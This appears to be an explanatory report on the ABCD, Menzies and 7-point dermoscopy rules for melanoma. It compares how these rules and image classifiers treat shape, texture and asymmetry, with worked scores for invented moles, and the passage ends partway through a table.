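# Should diagnostic AI learn the cues dermatologists use? Shape and texture in the ABCD, Menzies and 7-point dermoscopy rules

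## Moles, dermoscopy, and what shape and texture mean in a skin image

Melanoma is a cancer of melanocytes, the cells that give skin its pigment. The same cells make up naevi (singular naevus), the benign moles that almost everybody has, and an early melanoma can look like a naevus. Pham, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point*, describe the trade-off doctors face between missing an early melanoma and cutting out too many harmless moles.

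Dermatologists try to reduce both errors with dermoscopy, which uses a lit magnifier to show structures below the skin's surface. Many also use a scoring rule. The best known are the ABCD rule of dermoscopy, the Menzies method and the 7-point checklist, each of which classifies a mole by some mixture of asymmetry, colours and fine structures. Image classifiers now learn their own cues from the same kind of image, without any such rule. Whether they should use dermatologists' cues is partly a question of evidence, but it is hard even to state the question because "shape", "texture" and "asymmetry" mean different things in dermatology and computer vision.

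### Naevi, melanomas and the view through a dermatoscope

The skin's outer layer, the epidermis, ends at the surface in a dead, cornified layer. The dermis lies underneath. They meet at an uneven boundary, where ridges of epidermis, called rete ridges, reach down between pegs of dermis, called dermal papillae. Melanocytes normally sit along this boundary. A naevus is a benign growth of melanocytes, which often form rounded clusters called nests. A melanoma is a malignant growth of melanocytes. At the earliest stage, melanoma in situ, the cancer cells are confined to the epidermis and surgery can cure the patient. Later they invade the dermis and may spread through the body.

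Dermoscopy can reveal findings suspicious enough to justify removal, referral or follow-up, but the diagnosis of malignancy comes from a pathologist who examines the removed tissue under a microscope. Kittler (2021), in *Evolution of the Clinical, Dermoscopic and Pathologic Diagnosis of Melanoma*, describes agreement between pathologists as low to moderate, with most of the disagreement over small or flat lesions and those that resemble a Spitz naevus, a benign mole that can mimic melanoma. The diagnoses used to train and test a classifier are therefore least reliable for the small, flat lesions that early detection is meant to catch.

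A dermatoscope magnifies the skin, lights it and cuts the glare from its surface. Non-polarised instruments usually need direct contact and a film of liquid; cross-polarised ones can work without contact, and the two bring out different structures. Either way the doctor looks down on the lesion from above, whereas the pathologist usually studies vertical slices. Massone, Hofman-Wellenhof and colleagues (2021), in *Dermoscopic Criteria, Histopathological Correlates and Genetic Findings of Thin Melanoma*, bring the two views together. Melanin, the pigment, looks black in the cornified layer, brown at the boundary and grey-blue in the upper dermis, so colour serves as a rough depth gauge. The main dermoscopic structures have their own counterparts in the tissue:

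| Structure | What the doctor sees | What lies underneath |
|---|---|---|
| Pigment network | Brown lines forming a grid around paler holes | Pigmented rete ridges (the lines) and dermal papillae (the holes) |
| Dots | Specks under 0.1 mm across, black, brown or blue-grey | Small nests or clumps of melanin, at various depths |
| Globules | Round to oval bodies over 0.1 mm across | Larger nests at the boundary or in the upper dermis |
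| Streaks, pseudopods | Finger-like projections at the edge, some with a bulbous tip | Nests that have merged into tubes parallel to the surface |
| Blotch | A dark area with no visible structure | Melanin throughout the epidermis, or a large pigmented area in the dermis |
| Regression | White, scar-like areas with grey peppering | Scar tissue and pigment-laden scavenger cells |
| Blue-white veil | A structureless blue area under a white haze | Thickened epidermis above sheets of heavily pigmented cells |

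The 0.1 mm cutoff between dots and globules comes from *An intuitive explanation of dermoscopic structures* (2019). Kasuya, Aoshima and colleagues scanned 50 to 100 consecutive slices from each of six lesions and used a computer to reconstruct the view from above. With only six lesions, the study is more an illustration than a test. It showed that an irregular network in a benign Spitz naevus came from nests that had merged at the boundary. It also showed that part of a melanoma that looked blank through the dermatoscope contained a widened network of ridges packed with nests, so an area described as "structureless" may contain structure that the dermatoscope doesn't show.

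### How to read the accuracy figures

One small data set can illustrate most of the statistics used in this field. In *Asymmetry in Dermoscopic Melanocytic Lesion Images* (Seidenari, Pellacani and Grana, 2006), two clinicians jointly judged whether each of 459 lesions was asymmetric in its structures and colours. The reported percentages correspond to 61 of the 95 melanomas and 71 of the 364 naevi being judged asymmetric.

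Sensitivity is the share of melanomas that a test flags, here 61 out of 95, or 64%. Specificity is the share of naevi that it does not flag, here 293 out of 364, or about 80%. A more cautious reader flags more moles, which tends to raise sensitivity and lower specificity. In a meta-analysis of 100 studies that Pham and colleagues report, experienced dermatologists using dermoscopy reached 85.7% sensitivity and 81.3% specificity. Primary care physicians had higher specificity, 91.3%, but missed half the melanomas.

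A likelihood ratio converts such figures into a change of opinion about one mole. The positive likelihood ratio is the rate of flagging among melanomas divided by the rate among naevi: 0.642 / 0.195, or 3.3. It multiplies the odds of melanoma. Suppose that one mole in 50 in some clinic is a melanoma, which makes the odds 1 to 49. A verdict of "asymmetric" raises them to 3.3 to 49, a probability of about 6%. In the collection that Seidenari and colleagues used, where melanomas made up more than a fifth of the lesions, the same verdict meant a probability of 46%. (This assumes that the ratio carries over from one setting to the other, which it may not if the clinic's moles are easier or harder to judge.)

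An odds ratio compares the odds of being flagged in the two groups. These are 61 to 34 for melanomas and 71 to 293 for naevi, and dividing the first by the second gives 7.4. Odds ratios tend to look more impressive than likelihood ratios from the same data, but an "asymmetric" verdict multiplies the odds of melanoma by the likelihood ratio, which is 3.3 here, not by 7.4.

The area under the ROC curve, or AUC, is used when a test gives a score instead of a yes or no. The curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate as the cut-off moves. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen melanoma scores higher than a randomly chosen naevus. If two melanomas score 0.9 and 0.4, and three naevi score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the melanoma scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5. Seidenari and colleagues also wrote a program to score asymmetry.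 Its AUC was 0.963 on the lesions they had used to fit the formula, but only the 0.885 it reached on lesions they had held back is a guide to how it would perform on new patients.

### How a network comes by its cues

In those older programs, somebody decided that asymmetry mattered and wrote down how to compute it. A convolutional neural network instead learns its cues from labelled photographs. It has layers of small numerical filters, each of which slides across the image and computes a weighted sum of the values under it. Early layers typically respond to edges and spots of colour, later layers respond to combinations of these, and the last layer produces a probability for each diagnosis. The weights start out random or come from earlier training on other pictures. For each of thousands of photographs, the training software compares the network's output with the labelled diagnosis and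 shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Any pattern in the pixels that goes with the label can reduce the error, whether it is a blue-white veil or a surgeon's ink mark next to the mole. Pham and colleagues describe newer models, including vision transformers, that are first trained on far larger and more varied image sets and then adapted to skin. These models also learn their cues during training.

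### Three moles

This report uses the following terms to describe the cues a network has found. Contour asymmetry means that the two halves of a lesion's outline don't match when it is folded along an axis. Pattern asymmetry means that the colours or structures inside the lesion don't match across an axis, whatever its outline. Colour means the set of hues present, regardless of where they are. A dermoscopic structure is a named local feature inside the lesion, such as those in the table above. Texture is fine local variation in an image, and in a mole most of it is in the dermoscopic structures.

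Two rough checks help to tell these apart. Filling in the lesion with solid black preserves contour asymmetry and removes everything else. Viewing the lesion through a window a millimetre or two wide preserves texture and colour, but not their location within the lesion. Pattern asymmetry is lost in both cases, because judging it requires seeing the whole interior of the lesion at once.

The first of three example moles, the blotch mole, is round and evenly brown except for one dark blotch towards one side. Its outline is symmetric, but the blotch makes its interior asymmetric. Because the blotch is nearly featureless, the cue is its position, with fine texture contributing very little. The second, the lopsided mole, has an irregular outline, but the same delicate network covers its interior evenly. The third, the coarse-network mole, is round and symmetric about any axis, and only its texture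 is unusual, with thick network lines spread evenly across it.

### What "shape" and "asymmetry" cover

In computer vision, shape has usually meant the outline. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, an influential comparison of people and networks on everyday objects, Geirhos and colleagues (2018) tested for shape using black silhouettes and edge drawings. The blotch mole and the coarse-network mole would be the same black disc in silhouette.

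Programs for skin images have often treated asymmetry this way. *An Extensive Technique to Detect and Analyze Melanoma* (2017) lists asymmetry as a shape feature beside perimeter and compactness, and *Lesion Border Detection in Dermoscopy Images* (2010) describes software calculating it directly from the border. The program in *A feasibility study for a persistent homology based k-Nearest Neighbor search algorithm* (2016) first makes a mask, the set of pixels that belong to the lesion. It reflects each pixel across the lesion's long axis and calculates the percentage that land inside the mask, then does the same for other reflections, including one through the centre, and averages the results. The blotch mole would score close to 100%, which means perfect symmetry, because the mask doesn't record the blotch.

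A dermatologist using the ABCD rule would disagree. The online tutorial *ABCD Rule*, following Stolz and colleagues, instructs the reader to lay two perpendicular axes across the lesion, at the angle that gives the lowest score, and add a point for each axis across which the contour, colours or structures don't match. The blotch mole scores 1, because an axis through the blotch leaves two matching halves but the axis perpendicular to it does not. The lopsided mole also scores 1, or 2 if no axis divides its outline into matching halves. The two moles can therefore receive the same score, one because of its interior and the other because of its outline.

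The Menzies method does not consider a lesion's outline. *Menzies' Method for the Diagnosis of Melanoma*, a tutorial from the same site, requires symmetry of pattern across every axis through the centre. One of its example photographs shows a lesion much like the lopsided mole, uneven in shape but symmetrical in pattern. "Chaos", the screening step of a newer method called chaos and clues, is similar. Weber, Tschandl and colleagues (2018), in *Dermatoscopy of Neoplastic Skin Lesions*, define it as asymmetry of structure or colour and do not mention the outline.

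| | Blotch mole | Lopsided mole | Coarse-network mole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contour asymmetry | No | Yes | No |
| Pattern asymmetry | Yes | No | No |
| Unusual texture | Hardly | No | Yes |
| Mirror overlap of the mask | Near 100% | Lower | Near 100% |
| ABCD asymmetry score (0 to 2) | 1 | 1 or 2 | 0 |
| Menzies symmetry of pattern | Absent | Present | Present |

Some researchers have deliberately separated asymmetry of shape from asymmetry of colour or pattern. Carrera, Marchetti and colleagues (2016), in *Validity and Reliability of Dermoscopic Criteria Used to Differentiate Nevi From Melanoma*, had readers mark symmetry of contour and symmetry of pattern separately. *The Skincare project, an interactive deep learning system for differential diagnosis* (2020) computes eight asymmetry measures, two from the overlap of the lesion mask with its mirror images and six from the distance between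 the centre of each coloured region and the centre of the lesion. The program by Seidenari and colleagues measures only colour asymmetry. It divides the lesion into blocks, compares the colours in each block with those in its mirror image, and drops any block that has no partner, so that the outline cannot affect the result.

The two asymmetries are harder to separate in the clinic than in principle because they usually occur together. Seidenari and colleagues cite a study by Blum and colleagues in which the outline was asymmetric in 98% of melanomas and 77% of benign lesions, and the interior was asymmetric in 96% of melanomas and 63% of benign lesions. If most melanomas have both, a classifier could rely on either one, and we could not tell from its accuracy which it used.

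*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) uses a broader definition of shape from computer vision, which includes the outline and form of parts and their spatial arrangement. It defines texture as repetitive pattern and fine surface detail, and colour as chromatic information independent of layout. This definition of shape is nearer to what a dermatologist means by asymmetry, but it combines what the three moles were meant to separate. One way the paper suppresses shape is by cutting an image into square tiles and shuffling them. Doing this to a photograph of a mole would destroy both its outline and the position of any blotch. If a network then did worse, it might have relied on contour asymmetry, pattern asymmetry, or both.

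### Why "irregular network" is not purely texture

The clinical rules cannot be divided into asymmetry as shape and dermoscopic structures as texture, because the definitions of some structures include their distribution over the lesion. For dermoscopedia, an online reference work, Kittler compiled the terms that the International Dermoscopy Society agreed at its third consensus conference. There, a network is "atypical" if its lines vary more than usual in colour, thickness and spacing, and also if it is "asymmetrically distributed". A small window of the image may show uneven lines, but it cannot show uneven distribution over the lesion. *Dermoscopy of early melanomas*, for which 106 European dermatologists read images, uses the same wording for atypical network and also includes distribution in its definition of irregular dots and globules.

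The classification of other structures depends even more on arrangement. In Kittler's dictionary, dots are regular if they cluster at the centre of the lesion or sit on the lines of the network, and irregular anywhere else, whatever the individual dots look like. A blotch is irregular if there is more than one or if it lies off centre. The blotch mole therefore has an irregular blotch by definition, and a reader who marks both "asymmetry" and "irregular blotch" has recorded the same fact twice. Massone and colleagues also classify streaks by arrangement. They call streaks regular when they are arranged symmetrically around the edge of the lesion, a pattern known as starburst, and irregular when they appear at only some parts of the edge, though any one streak might look the same in either case.

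The coarse-network mole is hard to classify for the opposite reason. Its thick lines fit the consensus term "broadened network", which refers only to line width, but their even spread counts against calling the network atypical. The Menzies tutorial describes a broadened network as made of irregular, thick cords that are often thicker in places, so a strict reader might not find one in this mole.

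Carrera and colleagues distinguish rules based mainly on a lesion's overall organisation, such as the ABCD rule, from those based on atypical structures, such as the 7-point checklist. The Menzies method combines the two approaches. This division is useful, but it does not match the one between shape and texture. The 7-point checklist has no item for asymmetry, but it includes an atypical network and irregular streaks, dots, globules and blotches. Under the consensus definitions, a reader cannot judge most of these features without looking at where they lie in the lesion. A classifier restricted to small patches of skin could learn to detect thick network lines, but it could not apply the full clinical definition of an atypical network because half of that definition concerns the rest of the mole.

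## How the three rules weight shape, colour and structure

Doctors use the three rules to decide how much each finding, such as asymmetry or a dermoscopic structure, should count. The ABCD rule is a weighted sum. The Menzies method combines two findings that rule melanoma out with nine that point towards it, and the 7-point checklist assigns points to each finding. The researchers behind each rule started from a longer list of features, scored them on photographs of moles that pathologists had diagnosed, and kept the few that best separated melanomas from other moles.

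Before applying any of these rules, doctors decide whether a lesion is made of melanocytes. Menzies (2004) describes this step in a guide for primary care doctors. A pigment network, clustered globules, streaks or an even blue colour indicate a melanocytic lesion. Many small white or yellow cysts indicate a seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth of the epidermis. Doctors also apply the melanoma rule to lesions with none of the listed signs. Fine structure therefore matters before doctors count any points, even if the rule that follows gives it little weight.

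### The ABCD rule

Two different rules are called ABCD. Darrell Rigel, Robert Friedman and Alfred Kopf devised the older one, which is for the naked eye, at New York University in 1985. In Dermatology Times' *40 Years of the ABCDs* (2026), Rigel recalls that they showed 20 old slides to senior dermatologists, who recognised the melanomas immediately but often could say only that a lesion looked like one. Rigel and Friedman turned that impression into the criteria of asymmetry, border irregularity and colour variation. Kopf suggested adding size, so D stands for diameter; about 95% of the melanomas in the university's database were at least 6 mm across. *Early diagnosis of cutaneous melanoma* (2004) recommended keeping the diameter criterion and adding an E for "evolving", which covers changes in size, shape, colour, surface or symptoms. According to *Advances in the noninvasive diagnosis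 of melanoma*, the intended users were health professionals other than dermatologists.

The dermoscopic ABCD rule has no item for size. Its D is the number of different dermoscopic structures in the lesion. Unlike the naked-eye version, its B measures how abruptly the pigment stops at the edge rather than how ragged the outline is, so a perfectly symmetrical mole can have the highest border score.

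In *ABCD rule of dermatoscopy*, Stolz, Riemann and colleagues (1994) derived the rule from photographs of 62 naevi and 95 early melanomas, all less than 1 mm thick. They scored 31 features and randomly divided the lesions into training and test sets. Multivariate analysis of the training set reduced the 31 features to four.

The point of a multivariate analysis is to avoid counting the same information twice. Lesions with many colours also tend to be asymmetric, so a researcher who measured the strength of each feature separately and added the results would exaggerate the evidence. Fitting all the features together gives each one a weight for what it adds when the others stay the same. A feature that merely duplicates the others gets a weight near zero and can be dropped. The four that survived make up the total dermoscopy score:

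TDS = 1.3A + 0.1B + 0.5C + 0.5D

To score B, the reader divides the lesion into eight wedge-shaped segments and counts those in which the pigment pattern ends abruptly. C is the number of colours present out of white, red, light brown, dark brown, blue-grey and black. D is the number of structures present out of network, structureless areas, dots, globules and streaks. In the *ABCD Rule* tutorial, a structureless area counts only if it covers more than a tenth of the lesion, and dots or streaks count only if more than two are clearly visible, but a single globule is enough. White counts only where it is paler than the surrounding skin.

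| Item | Score | Weight | Smallest contribution | Largest contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: asymmetry | 0 to 2 | 1.3 | 0 | 2.6 |
| B: border | 0 to 8 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| C: colour | 1 to 6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| D: dermoscopic structures | 1 to 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Total | | | 1.0 | 8.9 |

Colour has the largest maximum score, 3.0, but every lesion has at least one colour and so receives at least 0.5 points. Colour scores can therefore differ between lesions by up to 2.5 points, slightly less than the 2.6 for asymmetry. Structure scores can differ by up to 2.0 points and border scores by up to 0.8. Asymmetry across one axis adds 1.3 points, compared with 0.5 for each extra colour or structure and 0.8 for abrupt edges in all eight segments.

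The ABCD rule scores texture by the number of kinds of structure present, adding 0.5 for each. Carrera and colleagues point out that the rule does not distinguish typical from atypical structures, so a delicate network and a grossly thickened one both add 0.5. If the coarse-network mole has two shades of brown, a gradual edge and no structure besides its network, its TDS is 0 + 0 + 1.0 + 0.5 = 1.5, and the score would be the same if the network were normal.

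A TDS above 5.45 means melanoma, one below 4.75 means a benign mole, and lesions in between are suspicious. Both cut-offs fall between multiples of 0.1 for convenience. Every weight is a multiple of 0.1, so every TDS is too, and no lesion can score exactly 4.75 or 5.45.

#### Does the outline count?

Published versions of the ABCD rule differ on whether asymmetry includes contour. Nachbar, Stolz and colleagues assessed asymmetry "with respect to color and structure" in *The ABCD rule of dermatoscopy* (1994). The tutorial adds contour, as does DermNet (2008), an online dermatology reference. The choice could change the score of the lopsided mole, which has an irregular outline and an even network, by anywhere from 0 to 2.6 points.

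In the narrower version, an irregular outline earns no points of its own, because A concerns the lesion's interior and B the sharpness of its edge. Programs that measure only the symmetry of the lesion mask therefore miss everything Nachbar and colleagues scored under A. Doctors who add points for contour are applying the 5.45 cut-off to a somewhat different score from the one Nachbar and colleagues tested.

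#### How well the rule did in its first tests

Stolz and colleagues reported 100% sensitivity and 90.3% specificity in the training set, and 97.9% and 90.3% in the held-back test set. The test results fit 47 of 48 melanomas detected and 28 of 31 naevi correctly classified as benign. They also reported a "diagnostic accuracy" of 92.2%, which matches 47 out of 51, the number of melanomas detected divided by all lesions that were melanomas or were classified as melanomas. This figure excludes correctly classified naevi, so it isn't comparable with the ordinary percentage of correct diagnoses.

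Nachbar and colleagues then tried the rule on patients in the clinic, scoring each lesion before its removal. Of 69 melanomas, 64 scored above 5.45, a sensitivity of 92.8%. Of 103 naevi, 93 scored below 5.45, a specificity of 90.3%. The average melanoma scored 6.79 and the average naevus 4.27, a gap of about 2.5 points, which is close to what a lesion scores for asymmetry across both axes. The two groups overlapped, with naevi scoring as high as 7.0 and one melanoma as low as 4.8.

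Two of the five missed melanomas were nodular, meaning they grew as a lump. They lacked asymmetry across both axes and had few colours or structures. Nachbar and colleagues suggest that a dermatoscope cannot light structures deep in a thick tumour. The ten false alarms included three dysplastic naevi (which have some irregular features under the microscope), two Spitz naevi and one inflamed naevus. Scratching or injury can raise three of the four items at once by changing a mole's symmetry, colours and structures.

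Doctors who assessed the same lesions without the rule identified 58 of the 69 melanomas, six fewer than were identified with it. Most of the referring doctors were experienced and had used a dermatoscope, although the study's abstract describes their assessments as diagnosis by the naked eye. The comparison is therefore mainly between dermoscopy with and without the rule, which makes the improvement stronger evidence for the scoring system.

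The lower cut-off, 4.75, has weaker support than it seems. Nachbar and colleagues found no melanomas that scored below it and took this as confirmation of the threshold. However, they advised removal only for lesions that scored 4.75 or more. The lower-scoring naevi were in the study because patients had asked to have them removed, and many other moles that looked clearly benign were not removed, so they were not in the data. The study would therefore usually have missed a low-scoring melanoma. The 5.45 cut-off is better supported for lesions that scored above 4.75, because pathologists examined those lesions whether they scored above or below 5.45.

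### The Menzies method

The Menzies method has no weights. It classes a lesion as melanoma if the lesion has at least one of nine "positive" features and neither of two "negative" features, which are a symmetrical pattern and a single colour. Either negative feature overrides any number of positive ones, so a doctor who finds a symmetrical pattern can stop there and call the lesion benign.

In the Menzies method, symmetry refers to the lesion's pattern, not its outline. Biological symmetry is only ever approximate, so a reader in doubt should treat the lesion as asymmetrical. Symmetry then can't be used to rule out melanoma in doubtful cases, which favours sensitivity over specificity.

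The definitions below come from Menzies and from the tutorial *Menzies' Method for the Diagnosis of Melanoma*.

| Positive feature | What the reader must find |
|---|---|
| Blue-white veil | Irregular, structureless blue under a white haze, never over the whole lesion |
| Multiple brown dots | Dark brown dots in concentrated patches, not thinly scattered |
| Multiple blue-grey dots | Patches of dots that resemble ground pepper |
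| Peripheral black dots or globules | Truly black ones, at or near the edge |
| Radial streaming | Finger-like extensions at the edge, never evenly all round |
| Pseudopods | Projections with bulbous ends at the edge, never evenly all round |
| Scar-like depigmentation | Pure white, well-defined, irregular areas |
| Broadened network | Thick, irregular network lines, usually in only part of the lesion |
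| Multiple colours | Five or six out of black, grey, blue, red, dark brown and tan |

Eight of the nine positive features in the Menzies method concern structures, and the other is a count of colours. Menzies counts blue and grey separately and excludes white, while the ABCD rule counts blue-grey as one colour and includes white. A lesion with tan, dark brown, blue and grey areas therefore has four colours under Menzies and three under the ABCD rule. One with tan, dark brown and scar-like white areas has two under Menzies and three under the ABCD rule.

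Some of the structural definitions have strict requirements for relative size or position. A pseudopod that grows out of a network must have a bulb at least twice as wide as the projection it sits on. A black globule at the edge is a positive feature, but Menzies warns that some dysplastic naevi have black dots or globules at the centre.

*Frequency and morphologic characteristics of invasive melanomas lacking specific surface microscopic features* (Menzies, 1996) describes how the features were selected. The researchers scored 72 features on a training set of 62 invasive melanomas and 159 other atypical lesions. Negative features had to be absent from every melanoma, and positive features had to be absent from more than 85% of the other lesions. In a related analysis of 72 features, Menzies and others found that 40 differed significantly between the two groups, and that blue-white veil,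 multiple brown dots, radial streaming and pseudopods each had a specificity above 95%.

The vetoes are absolute, but the original data do not rule out exceptions. None of the 62 melanomas had a symmetrical pattern, but the true rate could still be almost 5%, the highest rate at which a sample of 62 would contain no such case at least one time in 20.

Requiring only one positive feature catches many melanomas but also causes many false alarms, and the method's vetoes remove some of those. Suppose that each of the nine positive features occurred in 10% of naevi, independently of the others. The chance that a naevus had none of them would be 0.9⁹, or 39%, so without vetoes the rule would wrongly flag 61% of naevi. Real features tend to occur together, which makes the problem less severe than this.

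The complete method detected 98 of 107 melanomas, a sensitivity of 92%, with a specificity of 71%. More than half of these melanomas (62) had also been used to build the rule, and the other 45 came from a separate test set. Six of the nine missed melanomas were thin and pigmented and had a network. The other three were thicker, with little pigment and no network. All of the missed melanomas that patients had noticed had a history of change in colour, shape or size, which is not a criterion in any of the three dermoscopic rules.

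### The 7-point checklist

Experienced dermatologists often use no scoring rule. In what they call pattern analysis, they judge the lesion as a whole, from the full range of features they know. Argenziano and colleagues (1998), in *Epiluminescence microscopy for the diagnosis of doubtful melanocytic skin lesions*, tried to condense this into something that beginners could use. (Epiluminescence microscopy is an older name for dermoscopy.)

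The tutorial *7-Point Checklist* shows how much the checklist condensed dermoscopy terms. A 1990 consensus vocabulary had eight terms for pigment network, such as wide, narrow, broad and delicate, while the checklist has one item, atypical network. The checklist combines pseudopods and radial streaming, which are separate features in the Menzies method, into irregular streaks. It also combines white scar-like areas and grey-blue areas into regression structures. Unlike the other two rules, it includes an item for blood vessels.

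Argenziano and colleagues calculated an odds ratio for each criterion by multivariate analysis. Criteria with an odds ratio above 5 are "major" and earn 2 points, and those below 5 are "minor" and earn 1. A total of 3 or more means melanoma. The published figures do not include the logarithms in this table.

| Criterion | Odds ratio | Natural logarithm | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue-white veil | 11.1 | 2.41 | 2 |
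| Atypical vascular pattern | 7.42 | 2.00 | 2 |
| Atypical pigment network | 5.19 | 1.65 | 2 |
| Irregular pigmentation (blotches) | 4.90 | 1.59 | 1 |
| Regression structures | 3.89 | 1.36 | 1 |
| Irregular streaks | 3.01 | 1.10 | 1 |
| Irregular dots or globules | 2.93 | 1.08 | 1 |

The points are only a rough guide to how strongly each structure suggests melanoma. In the usual statistical model, the odds ratios of several findings multiply, so their logarithms add, and a faithful points system would give points in proportion to the logarithms. By that standard, an atypical network and an irregular blotch are almost equally strong evidence, at 1.65 and 1.59, yet the network gets twice as many points because it falls just above the dividing line. The points even reverse the order of some combinations. An irregular blotch with regression multiplies the odds by 4.90 × 3.89, or 19, but its score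 of 2 is too low for a diagnosis of melanoma. An atypical network with irregular globules multiplies the odds by 5.19 × 2.93, or 15, and its score of 3 is high enough. This loss of precision is reasonable for a sum that a doctor can do in their head.

In the 7-point checklist, a major criterion reaches the threshold only with at least one other finding, and minor criteria alone reach it only if there are at least three. The checklist has no item for the lesion's outline, the overall symmetry of its pattern or the number of colours, although colour is part of several definitions, most obviously that of the blue-whitish veil.

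The original definitions in the 7-point checklist are closer to pure texture than the later consensus wording. The tutorial defines an atypical network by its colour, irregular meshes and thick lines, without mentioning where in the lesion it lies. Blue-white veil, atypical vessels and regression need no particular arrangement either. Distribution is part of the definitions of irregular dots and globules, and it can also make pigmentation irregular. Under these definitions, the coarse-network mole could earn 2 points if its meshes were irregular as well as thick, which is one point short of a diagnosis, whereas it was far from the cut-off under the ABCD rule.

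#### The 1998 comparison

The study behind the checklist used 342 surgically removed lesions. *Seven Point Checklist*, a reference page by De Rosa, Russo, Argenziano and colleagues, lists 117 melanomas and 225 atypical naevi. Argenziano and colleagues used 57 melanomas and 139 naevi to calculate the odds ratios and choose the points, and kept the other 60 melanomas and 86 naevi as a test set. Readers who did not know the pathologist's diagnosis recorded the seven criteria for each lesion, its ABCD score and an overall diagnosis by pattern analysis. The counts below are approximate because they are calculated from the published percentages for the two sets combined.

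| Method | Sensitivity | Specificity | Melanomas missed (of 117) | Naevi called melanoma (of 225) | Positive likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7-point checklist | 95% | 75% | 6 | 56 | 3.8 |
| ABCD rule | 85% | 66% | 18 | 77 | 2.5 |
| Pattern analysis | 91% | 90% | 11 | 23 | 9.1 |

The checklist did better than the ABCD rule on both measures and helped two less experienced readers more. But the comparison slightly favoured the checklist, because the combined figures include the lesions from which Argenziano and colleagues had derived it, while the ABCD rule came from other patients in another country.

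The ABCD rule's specificity fell from 90.3% in the trial by Nachbar and colleagues to 66% in Argenziano's study, and its positive likelihood ratio fell from 9.6 to 2.5. A likely reason is that Nachbar and colleagues included some naevi that patients simply wanted removed, whereas all of Argenziano's were atypical and hence harder to tell from melanoma. The readers also differed, and Argenziano's looked at photographs instead of patients. For the same reasons, a comparison between a classifier and a clinical rule means little unless researchers test both on the same images.

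Pattern analysis produced fewer than half as many false alarms as the checklist, though it missed a few more melanomas. A stricter threshold could explain part of that trade-off, but the difference in likelihood ratios is large (9.1 for pattern analysis and 3.8 for the checklist). The experts probably used information that the seven criteria leave out, or weighed the criteria in a way that whole-number points cannot reproduce. If so, a classifier that used only the checklist's cues would follow a simplified version of dermatologists' judgment. Later comparisons have ranked the rules differently, so this one study does not settle which is best.

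### One lesion under all three rules

An invented lesion can show how these differences affect a diagnosis. It is round, with a smooth outline. A network of thick, unevenly spaced dark brown lines covers it from edge to edge on a light brown background. One side has black globules of various sizes and a patch of grey dots near the edge, and several finger-like streaks project from the edge there. The pigment ends abruptly in two of the eight border segments. The lesion has no veil, blotch, white area or visible blood vessels.

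Under the ABCD rule, A is 1 because the lesion is symmetrical about the axis through the globules and the centre but not about the axis at right angles to it. B is 2. C is 4, for light brown, dark brown, black and blue-grey, and D is 4, for network, streaks, dots and globules. The TDS is 1.3 + 0.2 + 2.0 + 2.0 = 5.5, which indicates melanoma. Since the outline is symmetrical, the result is the same whether or not the reader counts contour. The border score contributes least to the total, but with one abrupt segment fewer the TDS would be 5.4 and the lesion only suspicious. This combination of scores is realistic, since Nachbar and colleagues illustrate a melanoma with the same scores for asymmetry, colour and structures but five abrupt segments, for a total of 5.8.

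Under the Menzies method, the lesion has neither of the negative features that would rule out melanoma, because its pattern is asymmetrical and it has more than one colour. Only one positive feature is needed, and the lesion has four: broadened network, blue-grey dots, peripheral black globules and radial streaming. Its four colours are too few to count as the multiple-colours feature. The method clearly classifies the lesion as melanoma.

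The 7-point checklist gives 2 points for the atypical network and 1 each for irregular streaks, irregular globules and the grey dots, which count as a regression structure. The total is 5, which again means melanoma. De Rosa and colleagues show a similar case that scores 4, a melanoma in situ with grey peppering, an atypical network and irregular globules.

If the globules, streaks and grey dots lay on two opposite sides of the lesion instead of one, with everything else unchanged, the halves would match across both ABCD axes. A would fall to 0 and the TDS to 4.2, which is benign. The Menzies method, however, requires symmetry across every axis through the centre, and a diagonal fold would lay the globules of one side over plain network. The lesion would still lack the negative feature of symmetry, so the Menzies method would still classify it as melanoma.

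If the same features are spread evenly around the whole edge, the pattern is symmetrical across any axis. The Menzies result changes to benign, despite the thick network and grey dots. On the 7-point checklist, the streaks and globules are now regular and score nothing, but the network still scores 2 and the grey dots 1. The total is 3, the minimum for melanoma.

| Where the globules, streaks and grey dots lie | ABCD rule | Menzies method | 7-point checklist |
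|---|---|---|---|
| On one side | 5.5, melanoma | Melanoma | 5, melanoma |
| On two opposite sides | 4.2, benign | Melanoma | 4 or 5, melanoma |
| All round the edge | 4.2, benign | Benign | 3, melanoma |

The lesions in every row have the same circular outline, four colours and four kinds of structure, and differ only in how the colours and structures are arranged. The ABCD verdict changes once a lesion is symmetric about two perpendicular axes, while the Menzies verdict changes only when it is symmetric about every axis. The 7-point checklist verdict is the same in every row if the reader uses the 1998 definition of an atypical network. A reader who follows the later consensus wording might not call an evenly spread network atypical, and the last lesion would then score 1 on the checklist.

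A classifier that used only small patches, without their locations, could match the 1998 checklist by labelling all three versions melanoma, but it could not reproduce the ABCD or Menzies results.

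## When texture justifies suspicion but not a diagnosis of melanoma

The invented lesion kept the same structures in all three versions, yet two of the three rules gave a different result when the structures moved. It is mostly wrong to say that, under these rules, a lesion whose only abnormality is its dermoscopic structures can score as suspicious but never as melanoma. Unusual texture, like unusual shape or colour, is still only a reason to suspect melanoma, because nothing that a doctor sees through a dermatoscope establishes that a mole is malignant.

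### What each rule allows

Under the ABCD rule, structures alone cannot make a lesion suspicious. A symmetrical lesion with one colour and no abrupt edges scores 0.5 for colour and at most 2.5 for structures. Its maximum total of 3.0 is far below the suspicion threshold of 4.75.

Extra colours can raise the score further. With no points for asymmetry or border, the TDS is half the sum of the colour (C) and structure (D) scores, which cannot exceed 11. A sum of 10 gives a TDS of 5.0, which is suspicious, and only the full 11 gives 5.5, which indicates melanoma. Real symmetrical lesions are unlikely to come close to 11. The ones that Nachbar and colleagues illustrate have two colours and at most three structures.

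Shape alone can't produce a melanoma score either. A lesion with full points for asymmetry and border, but only one colour and one structure, scores 2.6 + 0.8 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 4.4, which is in the benign range. The table shows how many colour and structure points a lesion needs at each level of asymmetry. Every lesion has at least two of these points.

| Asymmetry score | Abrupt border segments | Points needed for "suspicious" | Points needed for "melanoma" |
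|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 11 |
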